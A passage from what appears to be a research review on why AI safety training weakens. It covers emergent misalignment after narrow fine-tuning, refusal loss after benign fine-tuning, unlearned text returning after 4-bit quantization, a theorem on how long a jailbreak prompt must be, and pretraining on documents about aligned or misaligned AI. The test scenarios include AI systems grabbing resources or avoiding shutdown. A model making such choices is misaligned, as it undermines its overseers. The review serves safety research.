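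What a model already knows affects how widely misalignment spreads after fine-tuning. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models to misbehave in one kind of task on one subject. Misalignment carried over more readily to the same task on a new subject than to a new task on the same subject. In experiments where they controlled the pretraining by using an artificial dataset, misalignment spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well and, for a difficult task, when a larger share of the pretraining examples were misaligned. Pretraining can therefore make a model easier to misalign even if later training does not move it back towards the base model.

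### Predicting where misalignment will appear

The base model's influence also shows up in predictions made before the narrow training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded the activations that each test question produced in the base model or the assistant, and measured their components along 150 random directions. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that discards weak predictors, to predict the harmlessness scores after fine-tuning from these measurements.

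On questions left out of the fit, the base model's activations accounted for 27% to 48% of the variation in harmlessness, depending on the dataset and tokens used. The assistant's activations accounted for 22% to 52%. Most of what makes the later harm predictable therefore seems to be present before post-training.

This relationship is much stronger than the 9% for the base model's own answers, but it does not show that the model reverts. Activations reflect what a question is about, and some questions leave more room for a harmful answer. A model could give criminal advice when asked for a quick way to make money, but it has few ways to give a harmful answer when asked to summarize a page of mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each question left for harm, without seeing any answers. Models trained to misbehave did so more often on the questions with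 higher ratings.

Activations from an unrelated model might predict the scores just as well, so researchers should test that before attributing the result to a particular model's prior. Different narrow datasets also led to different patterns of harm across the same questions, so the base model alone does not determine the pattern.

### Models that register harm but stop refusing

Fine-tuning on harmless data might instead make a model lose the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* with linear probes, which here used a weighted sum of a model's activations to predict whether a request was harmful. They fitted the probes to eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data.

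They took readings at the last token of the request, when the model has seen all of it, and at the last formatting token before the answer starts, where the model predicts the answer's first word. At each position, they measured how well the probe separated the two kinds of request:

separation = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread of the scores

They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. The table shows the median share of the original separation that remained. As a control, they used a probe for whether a request was long or short.

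| Probe and position | Refusal held up | Refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, end of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Harmfulness, just before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Length, end of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Length, just before the answer | 0.72 | 0.58 |

At the end of the request, the harmfulness probe worked as well as it had before fine-tuning, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones. The length probe also lost accuracy at this position, so fine-tuning changes the representations there in general, but the harmfulness probe's loss of accuracy followed the loss of refusal much more closely.

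Cao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a request for instructions on robbing a bank. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, the request scored 1.02 just before the answer. After training on Alpaca, the score fell to 0.52 and the model gave the instructions. After training on mathematics problems instead, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused.

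The 10-point threshold is arbitrary, but the result does not depend much on it. Across all the versions, the more compliance had risen, the less separation remained just before the answer (a rank correlation of −0.87). On requests from sources not used to train the probes, the models with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% before the answer. The separation at the end of the request was therefore less intact than it appeared in the main test.

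These results make it unlikely that models comply with harmful requests because they can no longer recognize them. They do not rule out reversion, because base models also distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so a model that had fully reverted could still do so and comply. Applying the same probes to the base versions, especially just before the answer, would help test for reversion. The probes show what information is present, but not whether the model uses it or whether the change before the answer causes the compliance.

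### Fast suppression and slow loss

Fine-tuning can stop a model from producing a behaviour long before the network loses what supports it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar in which each symbol could take several equivalent forms. They pretrained a small model on all the forms, then fine-tuned it on text that left out half of them. The model soon stopped producing the missing forms, but it could still process them correctly in its context for orders of magnitude longer.

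The two processes depend differently on the learning rate, η. Suppression comes from updates that consistently push the same way, so after t updates the weights have moved a distance of about ηt. The slow loss comes from random variation between updates, which partly cancels out and moves the weights only about η√t. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore:

suppression time ∝ 1/η
loss time ∝ 1/η²

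In the experiments, halving the learning rate doubled the time to suppression and quadrupled the time to loss, as predicted. During the slow phase, the weights kept drifting away from their pretrained values unless an explicit penalty held them close.

A similar pattern appeared in a model pretrained on English and French. When the model was fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped writing French well before the 100th update, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only later. A little French training before that deterioration restored the model's French immediately, while relearning afterwards was much harder.

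Refusal may behave the same way, which would explain why ten safety examples restored it in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. But Luo and colleagues studied abilities built up over a whole pretraining run. A model learns refusal largely in a short post-training stage, so it may be less durable. In two small coding models, Luo and colleagues saw the separation between fast and slow forgetting only in some cases.

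Training can also suppress bad behaviour without erasing it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI removed GPT-4o's emergent misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless examples. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in standard tests, but misalignment returned on two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that such recoveries can partly reflect the length of the training answers. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones.

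### Which kind of damage is it?

When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal, it seems mostly to suppress it. The model still detects that a request is harmful, the change appears just before the answer, and a few examples can undo it. Some of the weakening could also be partial reversion to the base model, since suppressing what post-training added would give the base model's tendencies more influence.

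Emergent misalignment looks more like new learning that draws on characters the model could already represent than like a return to the base model. It can appear in base models and can make a model more harmful than its base version, and reversion explains neither result. Suppressing assistant features contributes to emergent misalignment but does not seem sufficient on its own.

The clearest signs of reversion are in style and confidence. Fine-tuned models assign lower probability to the assistant's usual wording, and their later layers move partway towards the base model's. Nobody has shown that these changes reflect a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour, because training on almost any text that an assistant would not have written could have the same effect.

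## Losses without further training: quantization and adversarial prompts

Fine-tuning is an imperfect test of whether models revert to what they learned in pretraining, because even harmless examples teach a model something new. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, largely avoids this problem because it changes the weights slightly without training the model on anything. If any disturbance to the weights is enough to undo safety training and bring back the base model's behaviour, quantization should do so too.

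### How rounding can cancel training

A simple quantizer rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the size of the step for a group of weights as

step = largest absolute weight / 2^(N − 1)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.08, the step is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits.

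Suppose safety training changed one weight from 0.031 to 0.033. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.03, so the quantized model is the same as if training had not changed that weight. At 8 bits, they round to 0.03125 and 0.033125, which preserves most of the change. *QUAIL* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) both use this arithmetic to explain why coarse rounding can undo training.

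But a whole network behaves differently from a single weight. If the same training moved another weight from 0.034 to 0.036, its rounded value would jump from 0.03 to 0.04, five times the original change. When weights are spread evenly between the grid points, a shift of 0.002 carries one in five across a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by 0.01, so the average change is still 0.002. Rounding makes the effect of training noisier but doesn't remove it, unless something disrupts this averaging.

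### Unlearned text that comes back

The clearest evidence that rounding can undo training comes from unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to models that had learned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Each method combines a way of forgetting (gradient ascent or negative preference optimization, NPO) with a way of protecting the model's other knowledge. The table shows how closely the models reproduced the news articles, on a scale from 0 to 100.

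| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 |
| Gradient ascent, training on text to keep | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 |
| NPO, training on text to keep | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 |
| Trained without the articles | 20.8 | not reported | 18.5 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed little, but at 4 bits three of the four unlearned models reproduced the articles about as well as the original model did at the same precision. The control in the last row, a model that had never trained on the articles, got no better at reproducing them when rounded, so in the unlearned models rounding restored knowledge that was still in the weights.

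This paper is the source of the widely repeated 83% figure, which is an average across the unlearning methods that protect other knowledge. With those methods, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. In one case with the Harry Potter books, retention rose from 13% to 89%. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly cites the average as a maximum, saying that models can recover "up to 83%" of unlearned information.

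The percentages also depend on the baseline. The 89% is a share of what the original model could still reproduce after rounding. As a share of its full-precision score, it would be 76%. The choice of baseline probably explains why *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the news results as a rise from about 13% to only 54%.

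The original models had learned the text through fine-tuning. Rounding cancelled the small change made by later unlearning and returned the models to that fine-tuned state, so none of this shows a return to pretraining.

### A fault in how the trainers stored the weights

If rounding preserves small changes on average, it should not have restored so much. In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) traced the problem to the software that did the unlearning, including the code that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used. This software kept the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number.

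At the learning rate commonly used for unlearning, an update moves a weight by about 0.00001. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so the software rounds the weight back to its old value at every step. Near 0.001, the gap is about 0.000008, so the update changes the weight. As a result, between 83% and 95% of the weights never moved in the two most widely used unlearning benchmarks. The changes were concentrated in weights close to zero, which some 4-bit formats round to zero or to one of a few tiny values. The averaging fails there because those weights are not spread evenly across the grid.

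Yuan and Yuan then changed only how the software stored each update. They used stochastic rounding, which goes up or down at random but favours the nearer value, so small updates survive on average. After 4-bit quantization, the score for reproducing the news articles was 0.09 instead of 30.2. Those models had forgotten more than they should, so the researchers also compared models they had stopped training earlier. In these models, quantization raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary storage and 2.1 points with stochastic rounding. The updates were also larger with stochastic rounding, which may account for part of the improvement.

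Another measurement supports the simpler account less than it first seems to. In *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), standard unlearning methods moved fewer than 1% of the weights by at least half a 4-bit step, compared with 5.6% for a method that concentrates its edits in a few layers. But a much smaller edit can change the rounded value of a weight that is already near a boundary. The typical edit under the standard methods was about a sixth of a step, so if the weights were evenly spread, roughly one in six would have rounded to a different value. The concentrated method also didn't clearly hold up better. Going from 8 to 4 bits raised its memorization score from 2.04 to 2.44, while the scores for two standard methods rose from 3.12 to 3.68 and from 5.32 to 5.94.

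Safety training could have the same weakness if its updates were equally small and stored in the same way. *DAQ* (2026) raises this concern about post-training in general, and proposes quantizers that try to preserve the difference between the assistant and its base model. But the weakness would depend on the size and location of the updates, not on whether the trained behaviour goes against pretraining.

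### What rounding does to refusal

Rounding can make assistants less safe, but some of the strongest examples look like general damage. Wee and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits and tested it on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety. The base model scored 50.3. The assistant scored 62.6 before rounding and 37.5 after simple rounding, and its average on general ability tests fell from 68 to 35. If the assistant had been returning to its base version, its safety score would have stopped near 50 and it would have kept its general abilities.

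More careful quantizers left the safety score between 51.6 and 57.5. These versions also scored below the base model on general ability, so their safety scores may not reflect a partial return to the base model's behaviour. Wee and colleagues' method penalizes resemblance to the base model's predictions while it prepares the weights for rounding. It raised the safety score to 60.1, 2.6 points above the best alternative, but the gains on two other models were under one point.

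*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared compressed versions of six small models with their originals. In nine versions, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while measured text quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to help choose the rounded values. A popular 4-bit format called Q4_K_M never changed the judged refusal rate by more than three points. In all the AWQ and GPTQ versions, the activation direction associated with refusal was almost unchanged (a cosine similarity above 0.97), so an intact direction is weak evidence that a model will refuse.

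### Rounding errors compared with random changes

These losses might occur because refusal is so delicate that any change of this size weakens it, or because of the particular errors that a quantizer makes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, take roughly the first view, after finding that random noise in the weights or activations made aligned models less safe.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, separated the effect of the size of rounding errors from the effect of their pattern by testing versions of the model whose weights change by as much as in rounding, but in a different pattern. If rounding takes a weight from 0.033 to 0.03, the error is −0.003. The mirrored version adds 0.003 instead, which gives 0.036. The shuffled version gives each weight the error of another weight in its group, and the Gaussian version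 adds Gaussian noise of the same overall size.

Kaya tested three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters in two situations. In one, a copy of the model edited to stop refusing wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request, and the original model had to continue it. In the other, the model received an adversarial prompt and began the answer itself.

| Change at 4 bits, in points | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
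|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Compliance, free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these shifts were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. With a forced start, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. The increase was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels, with a wide margin of error. The automatic judge's estimate was lower mainly because it missed answers that the length limit cut off just as they became harmful. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the adversarial prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

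The controls test where these two shifts came from.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| AWQ, also 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M, also 4-bit | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Random changes of the same size shifted the models in both directions, and these shifts nearly cancelled out on average. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated shift, although neither reversed result was significant on its own. When Kaya scaled the error up, the shift grew roughly in proportion. At half the real error, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, while a standard measure of its predictions barely changed.

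Wang, Deng and colleagues offer a formula that helps to interpret this. For a small change to the weights, E, the effect on a measured quantity is about

g · E + ½ E · H · E

Here g is the slope, the effect of a small change in each weight, and H is the curvature, how the slope changes as the weights change. They argue that unlearning leaves a model at the bottom of a narrow valley, where the curvature is high and even a small change to the weights in any direction brings the forgotten text back.

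Reversing E flips the sign of the formula's first term and leaves the second unchanged, which lets us separate the two explanations for refusal. Half the difference between the real and mirrored results estimates the first term, and half their sum estimates the second. These estimates are 4.6 and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B, and −7.0 and −3.3 for Llama. Most of each shift therefore came from how the particular errors lined up with the slope. If refusal sat in a narrow valley, the second term would dominate and random errors would reliably weaken refusal. Liu and colleagues' results could still hold for more noise or for other models.

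These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models generally revert towards their pretrained behaviour. One of the two clear shifts was towards less compliance. Stronger evidence comes from the quantized copies of Qwen2.5-3B, which all had the same base model and safety training. Only some formats made the model more harmful, and the base model's behaviour can't explain that difference. However, Kaya did not test the base models, and three small models with six random versions for each shift are not enough to rule out a weak general tendency to revert.

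Rounding can even be chosen to restore safety. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the quantizer's settings to keep the activations for harmful and harmless requests apart. Applied to versions of Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning, some of it on harmful examples, the method lowered the average harmful score from 37.3% to 7.6%. It uses harmful requests to choose the rounding, so it isn't a neutral disturbance, but rounding evidently doesn't inherently move a model back towards its base version.

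### The same preference, taught in two ways

One experiment, though not on a safety behaviour, comes close to holding the pretraining prior fixed. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) taught copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to name the panda as their favourite animal. Some copies learned this from number sequences that never mention pandas but were written by a version of the same model that already preferred them, an effect called subliminal learning. Others learned it from ordinary text about pandas, and Masud and Shefa stopped training these when their preference was about as strong as the first group's. They then applied two 4-bit quantizers, HQQ and NF4, whose errors were almost the same size.

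| Precision | Learned from numbers | Learned from panda text | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 54% | 51% | 17% |
| 4-bit, HQQ | 64% | 51% | 17% |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 29% | 52% | 18% |

The percentages are the average probability of answering "panda". Quantizing with HQQ strengthened the hidden preference and quantizing with NF4 removed most of it, while the openly taught preference barely changed. Shuffling HQQ's quantization errors within small groups of weights left the hidden preference at 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength.

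The behaviour, the starting model and the trained rate were nearly the same in both cases, so conflict with pretraining cannot explain why one version was so much less stable. This supports the view that a behaviour's fragility depends on how the model learned it. However, the evidence covers only one preference in one model, with two training runs of each kind, and what holds for a preference for pandas may not hold for refusal.

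Masud and Shefa also checked whether rounding had erased the training. Under both quantizers, over 99% of the change to the weights remained when measured along its original direction. NF4 therefore suppressed the preference without moving the weights back towards their earlier values. An auditor who checked only the weights would have missed a large change in behaviour, both here and in Glass and colleagues' experiments on edited models.

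### Why adversarial prompts work

An adversarial prompt gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse, without changing any weights. The standard account of why this is possible comes from an early study, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023), which proposed two causes.

Adversarial prompts can exploit competing objectives or mismatched generalization. Objectives compete because developers train an assistant both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict so that the model complies. Generalization is mismatched because pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and answer a harmful request in a form that the safety examples never covered.

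Only the second cause resembles elasticity, since it also depends on the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. But it predicts that a model will fail on inputs its safety training didn't cover, not that it will lose behaviour it had learned. Competing objectives may have little to do with the base model, because post-training teaches much of the tendency to help.

Later work has mostly refined this account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts failures by which stages of training covered the kind of language in the prompt. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) looks for mismatched generalization by combining types of attack that a model resists individually, on the theory that the combination falls outside its safety training. Lu and colleagues' role-play experiments suggest a more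 specific mechanism, in which the prompt moves the model away from the Assistant character.

### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rare but not impossible leaves some prompt that brings it back. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

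P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

The weight α is the bad part's share before any prompt is given. A prompt changes the weights of the two parts, much as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. Each sentence that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises the odds that the rest of the text comes from P₋. With enough such sentences, the bad part dominates, however small α was.

The theorem puts a number on this. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and γ is a negative number that the bad part's average score never exceeds. A prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

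(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The quantity β measures how easily the two parts can be told apart. It is a lower bound on the average KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence, given text from the bad part.

If α is one in a million, β is 2 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives (13.8 + 2.3 + 1.4)/2, or about nine sentences. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only three or four sentences. Choosing the best of many answers also adds protection slowly, because the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers.

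The theorem rests on stronger assumptions than its common summary, that any behaviour with a nonzero probability can be elicited. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so the condition that α is above zero rules out very little. The theorem also assumes that the bad part stays distinguishable from the good part after any number of sentences, and that it keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt contains. A model that refuses reliably in every context has no such part, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also covers only models with fixed weights, no outside filter on their inputs or answers, and room for a long enough prompt.

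Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they used a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat fine-tuned to behave badly in place of P₋, the bad part. Prompts sampled from this copy made the original assistant behave badly after about three sentences, close to what their estimates of α and β implied. This supports the general picture, though the estimates came from the same experiment and the copy only approximates P₋.

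They also found that β was about five times larger in the assistant than in the pretrained model. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer (lower α) but also easier to single out (higher β). For example, if training lowered α from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million but raised β from 2 to 10, the required prompt would shrink from five sentences to three.

The theorem's mathematics also works with the good and bad parts swapped. If its conditions hold that way round, a prompt can bring out good behaviour, much as describing a polite assistant made Pythia 12B refuse far more often. The result therefore depends on how common a behaviour is in the finished model and how easily text can signal it, with no special role for the pretraining prior.

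### Why prompts and later training can give different rankings

A behaviour that a prompt easily overrides may still survive later training, and the reverse is also possible. A prompt changes which of the model's existing behaviours appears, so its effect depends on how strongly the text favours one behaviour over another. Later training changes the weights, so its effect depends on whether the new examples push against the behaviour and how far the model generalizes from them. The effect of quantization depends on how the rounding errors line up with the weights that the behaviour relies on.

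Earlier experiments show that a model's resistance to adversarial prompts can differ greatly from its resistance to further training. Qi and colleagues' deeper safety training nearly eliminated one weakness to prompts, but training on 100 harmful examples still undid much of the same model's safety. A backdoored behaviour can survive a great deal of further training and still depend entirely on a few words in the prompt.

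Even two tests that use only prompts can give different results. In Kaya's experiments, quantization made Qwen2.5-3B less safe when it had to continue a compliant opening, but not when it chose its own opening words. Llama-3.2-3B changed only when it chose its own opening words. When Kaya forced a generic compliant opening on the same adversarial prompts, Llama's shift disappeared, so the difference between the tests didn't come only from the choice of prompts.

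How well behaviours resist prompts is therefore weak evidence about which will erode first under later training. The same is true of the finding that models gave up implanted facts in debate, and of adversarial tests on models that saw safety data during pretraining.

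## Does a behaviour last longer if it is taught during pretraining?

If later training erodes safety because safe behaviour contradicts the base model, developers should be able to make safety last by changing the base model. Several groups tried this in 2026 by adding safety material to the pretraining text.

If safety does last longer in a model that was taught it during pretraining, there are three possible reasons. First, the base model may already predict that an assistant will decline to help with breaking into a neighbour's email account. Post-training then has less to change, and a model that reverts to its base behaviour does less harm. Second, the model may have been trained on more safety data than post-training alone provides. Third, the same examples may shape a network differently when it is trained on them early rather than late. Most of the experiments change more than one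 of these factors at once.

### Teaching a model what to expect of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For the first model, they added synthetic documents, such as articles and lecture transcripts, about AI systems that face high-stakes choices and act as their developers would want. For the second, they added documents in which the AI systems misbehave. The added documents made up about 1% of each model's training tokens. The third model had no added documents, and for the fourth, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI from the training text.

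The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions. On those, the documents about aligned AI cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On the other 1,503 questions the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the right answers to the scenarios in the documents.

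All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action on the covered questions. For the last column, the model was told at the start of the conversation that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Change to the training text | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the prompt |
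|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned AI added at the very end | 1% | 15% | 9% |

With the prompt, the model that had read about aligned AI throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with no added documents. This difference is large given that both models had the same post-training. But the safety examples in that post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training may have left the difference in place because it barely addressed those behaviours. OLMo 2 7B, an existing open model, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time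 with the same prompt and without this treatment, although it was also more capable.

The results for misaligned AI are hard to explain with a simple account based on the prior. Documents about misbehaving AI made the base model behave worse, but after post-training it behaved better than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. The improvement appeared only when the documents were included throughout pretraining. When they were added in midtraining or at the very end, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time.

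Marks and colleagues recommended adding stories about AIs with desirable traits. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of fiction about virtuous characters, but these worked much less well than the documents about specific choices. Those documents also resembled the test scenarios more closely, so the comparison was not a fair test of fiction.

### Harmless and harmful training afterwards

To test whether the models would revert to their earlier behaviour, Tice and colleagues trained them on about 1.86 million more conversations (728 million tokens) of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally kept the rate of misaligned choices they had at the end of post-training, whatever text they had been pretrained on. Tice and colleagues saw no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe.

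We can learn little here from the model trained on text about aligned AI. Its rate was 9% before post-training and 13% after, so a complete return to the base model's behaviour would have made it slightly safer. The model trained on text about misaligned AI is a better test, because post-training had lowered its rate from 51% to 27%. Later training did not bring the rate back to 51%.

This test was gentle, though, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in both midtraining and post-training, and the programming examples came from the same family of datasets as the post-training data. Nothing in the later data clearly pushed against the behaviour, so the view that later training removes what it pushes against also predicts that the models would stay as they were.

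Fine-tuning on harmful data gave the opposite result. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. All 12 combinations of model and dataset produced emergent misalignment. For example, after fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model whose pretraining included text about aligned AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. None of the four kinds of pretraining was consistently better than the others.

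A favourable prior therefore did not protect the models against training that opposed it. Reversion to pretrained behaviour can't explain this failure, because the base version of that model chose the aligned action about 91% of the time.

### When should the safety data start?

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced safety material. They introduced it from the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until they introduced it, a model saw only text that a classifier had judged safe.

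Sam and colleagues used three forms of safety material. They replaced some harmful passages with versions that kept the useful facts and explained the dangers. They turned the most harmful passages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request. They also inserted a special marker at random places in harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harm.

The marker allows a second way of generating answers. Ordinary top-k sampling picks each token at random from the few most likely ones. SafeBeam instead keeps ten partial answers at a time and discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next.

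After standard post-training, the models learned from a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. The safest starting point then depended on how the model generated its answers:

| Way of generating answers | Safest start after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | After about 20% of pretraining, with a start at the beginning also doing well |
| SafeBeam | At the beginning |

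With top-k sampling, starting at 60% was among the safest choices before the mathematics training but not after it. The paper's overall recommendation is to start between 20% and 60%, but its results favour the early end of that range for durability.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a short delay may help because the network first forms stable representations of language, which the safety material can then fit into. SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the marker and harmful content, and an early start gives the model more time to learn that link. The earliest start also made harmful and safe text easiest to tell apart in the models' activations. But the earliest start didn't clearly give the safest answers under top-k sampling, which is consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that a model can recognize harm without declining to help.

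Starting earlier also means training on more safety data, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. But safety did not increase steadily with the amount of data, which suggests that quantity isn't the whole explanation. The comparison also seems to rest on one pretraining run for each starting point. Sam and colleagues report how much the attack results vary across repeated samples, but a second pretraining run could have ranked the starting points differently.

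### Safe text can still teach unsafe behaviour

Among Sam and colleagues' models, the one pretrained only on safe text was the least safe under top-k sampling before any post-training. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Beyond Safe Data*. They invented a world of drugs and their effects, and pretrained small models on text about it. In this world, asking what a drug does is harmless, but asking which drug causes heart failure is harmful because the answer could be used to hurt someone.

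Removing every statement of the harmful kind from the training data did not keep the model safe after harmless fine-tuning, when attacks still produced harmful answers 43% of the time. The model had read that a certain drug leads to heart failure, and could work backwards from that to answer the harmful question. Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings left the rate at 62%.

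Inserting a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after each passage of the filtered text worked best. With these verdicts, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning was 2%, and accuracy on harmless questions was 75%. The method also made prompt attacks and fine-tuning attacks less successful in larger models trained on real web text. However, Li and colleagues kept the verdicts in post-training too, and a verdict of "Unsafe" makes the model stop writing. Some of the durability may therefore come from this check and not from what the model learned in pretraining.

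The effect of filtering can last much longer when it removes knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had filtered biological-threat material out of the pretraining text. The models still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens about such threats. By contrast, Qi and colleagues needed only 100 harmful examples to undo most of a model's refusals. Undoing a refusal only requires changing how a model responds to a question it can already answer, but a model that never learned the material has to learn it first.

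### Why an early start might protect a behaviour

The clearest evidence on timing comes from research outside safety. Feng and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, trained them on a specialized subject such as music, and then trained them on another, such as chemistry. For some of the models, the pretraining data also included part of the text on the first subject.

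In one experiment with the smaller model, Feng and colleagues continued the music training until performance stopped improving. At that point, early exposure made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music text. After the chemistry training, however, the models with more early exposure predicted music text better. As with Sam and colleagues' late start, performance before the later training did not indicate how well it would last.

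Those models had seen more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model saw each piece of music text exactly once. They varied only how much of it came during pretraining and how much in the dedicated stage afterwards. Moving some of it into pretraining made the predictions worse at first but better after the chemistry training. Starting out worse can't explain this result, because it would only make a model lose less, not end up with better predictions.

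Feng and colleagues explain this with a simple linear network in which each feature has a strength, s, equal to the product of two weights, a and b. When training calls for a strength of t, a single update changes a by an amount proportional to

v · (t − a · b) · b

The change in b has the same form, with a in place of the final b. Here v measures how much the training data activate the feature, so the update is zero if they never activate it. The update is also close to zero if both weights are, however much the feature would help fit the data.

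A model might have one feature that is shared by all the training stages and another that is specialized, meaning that only the music text activates it. The shared feature's target strength is 1 for the web text and the chemistry text, and 4 for the music text. The specialized feature's target strength is 10.
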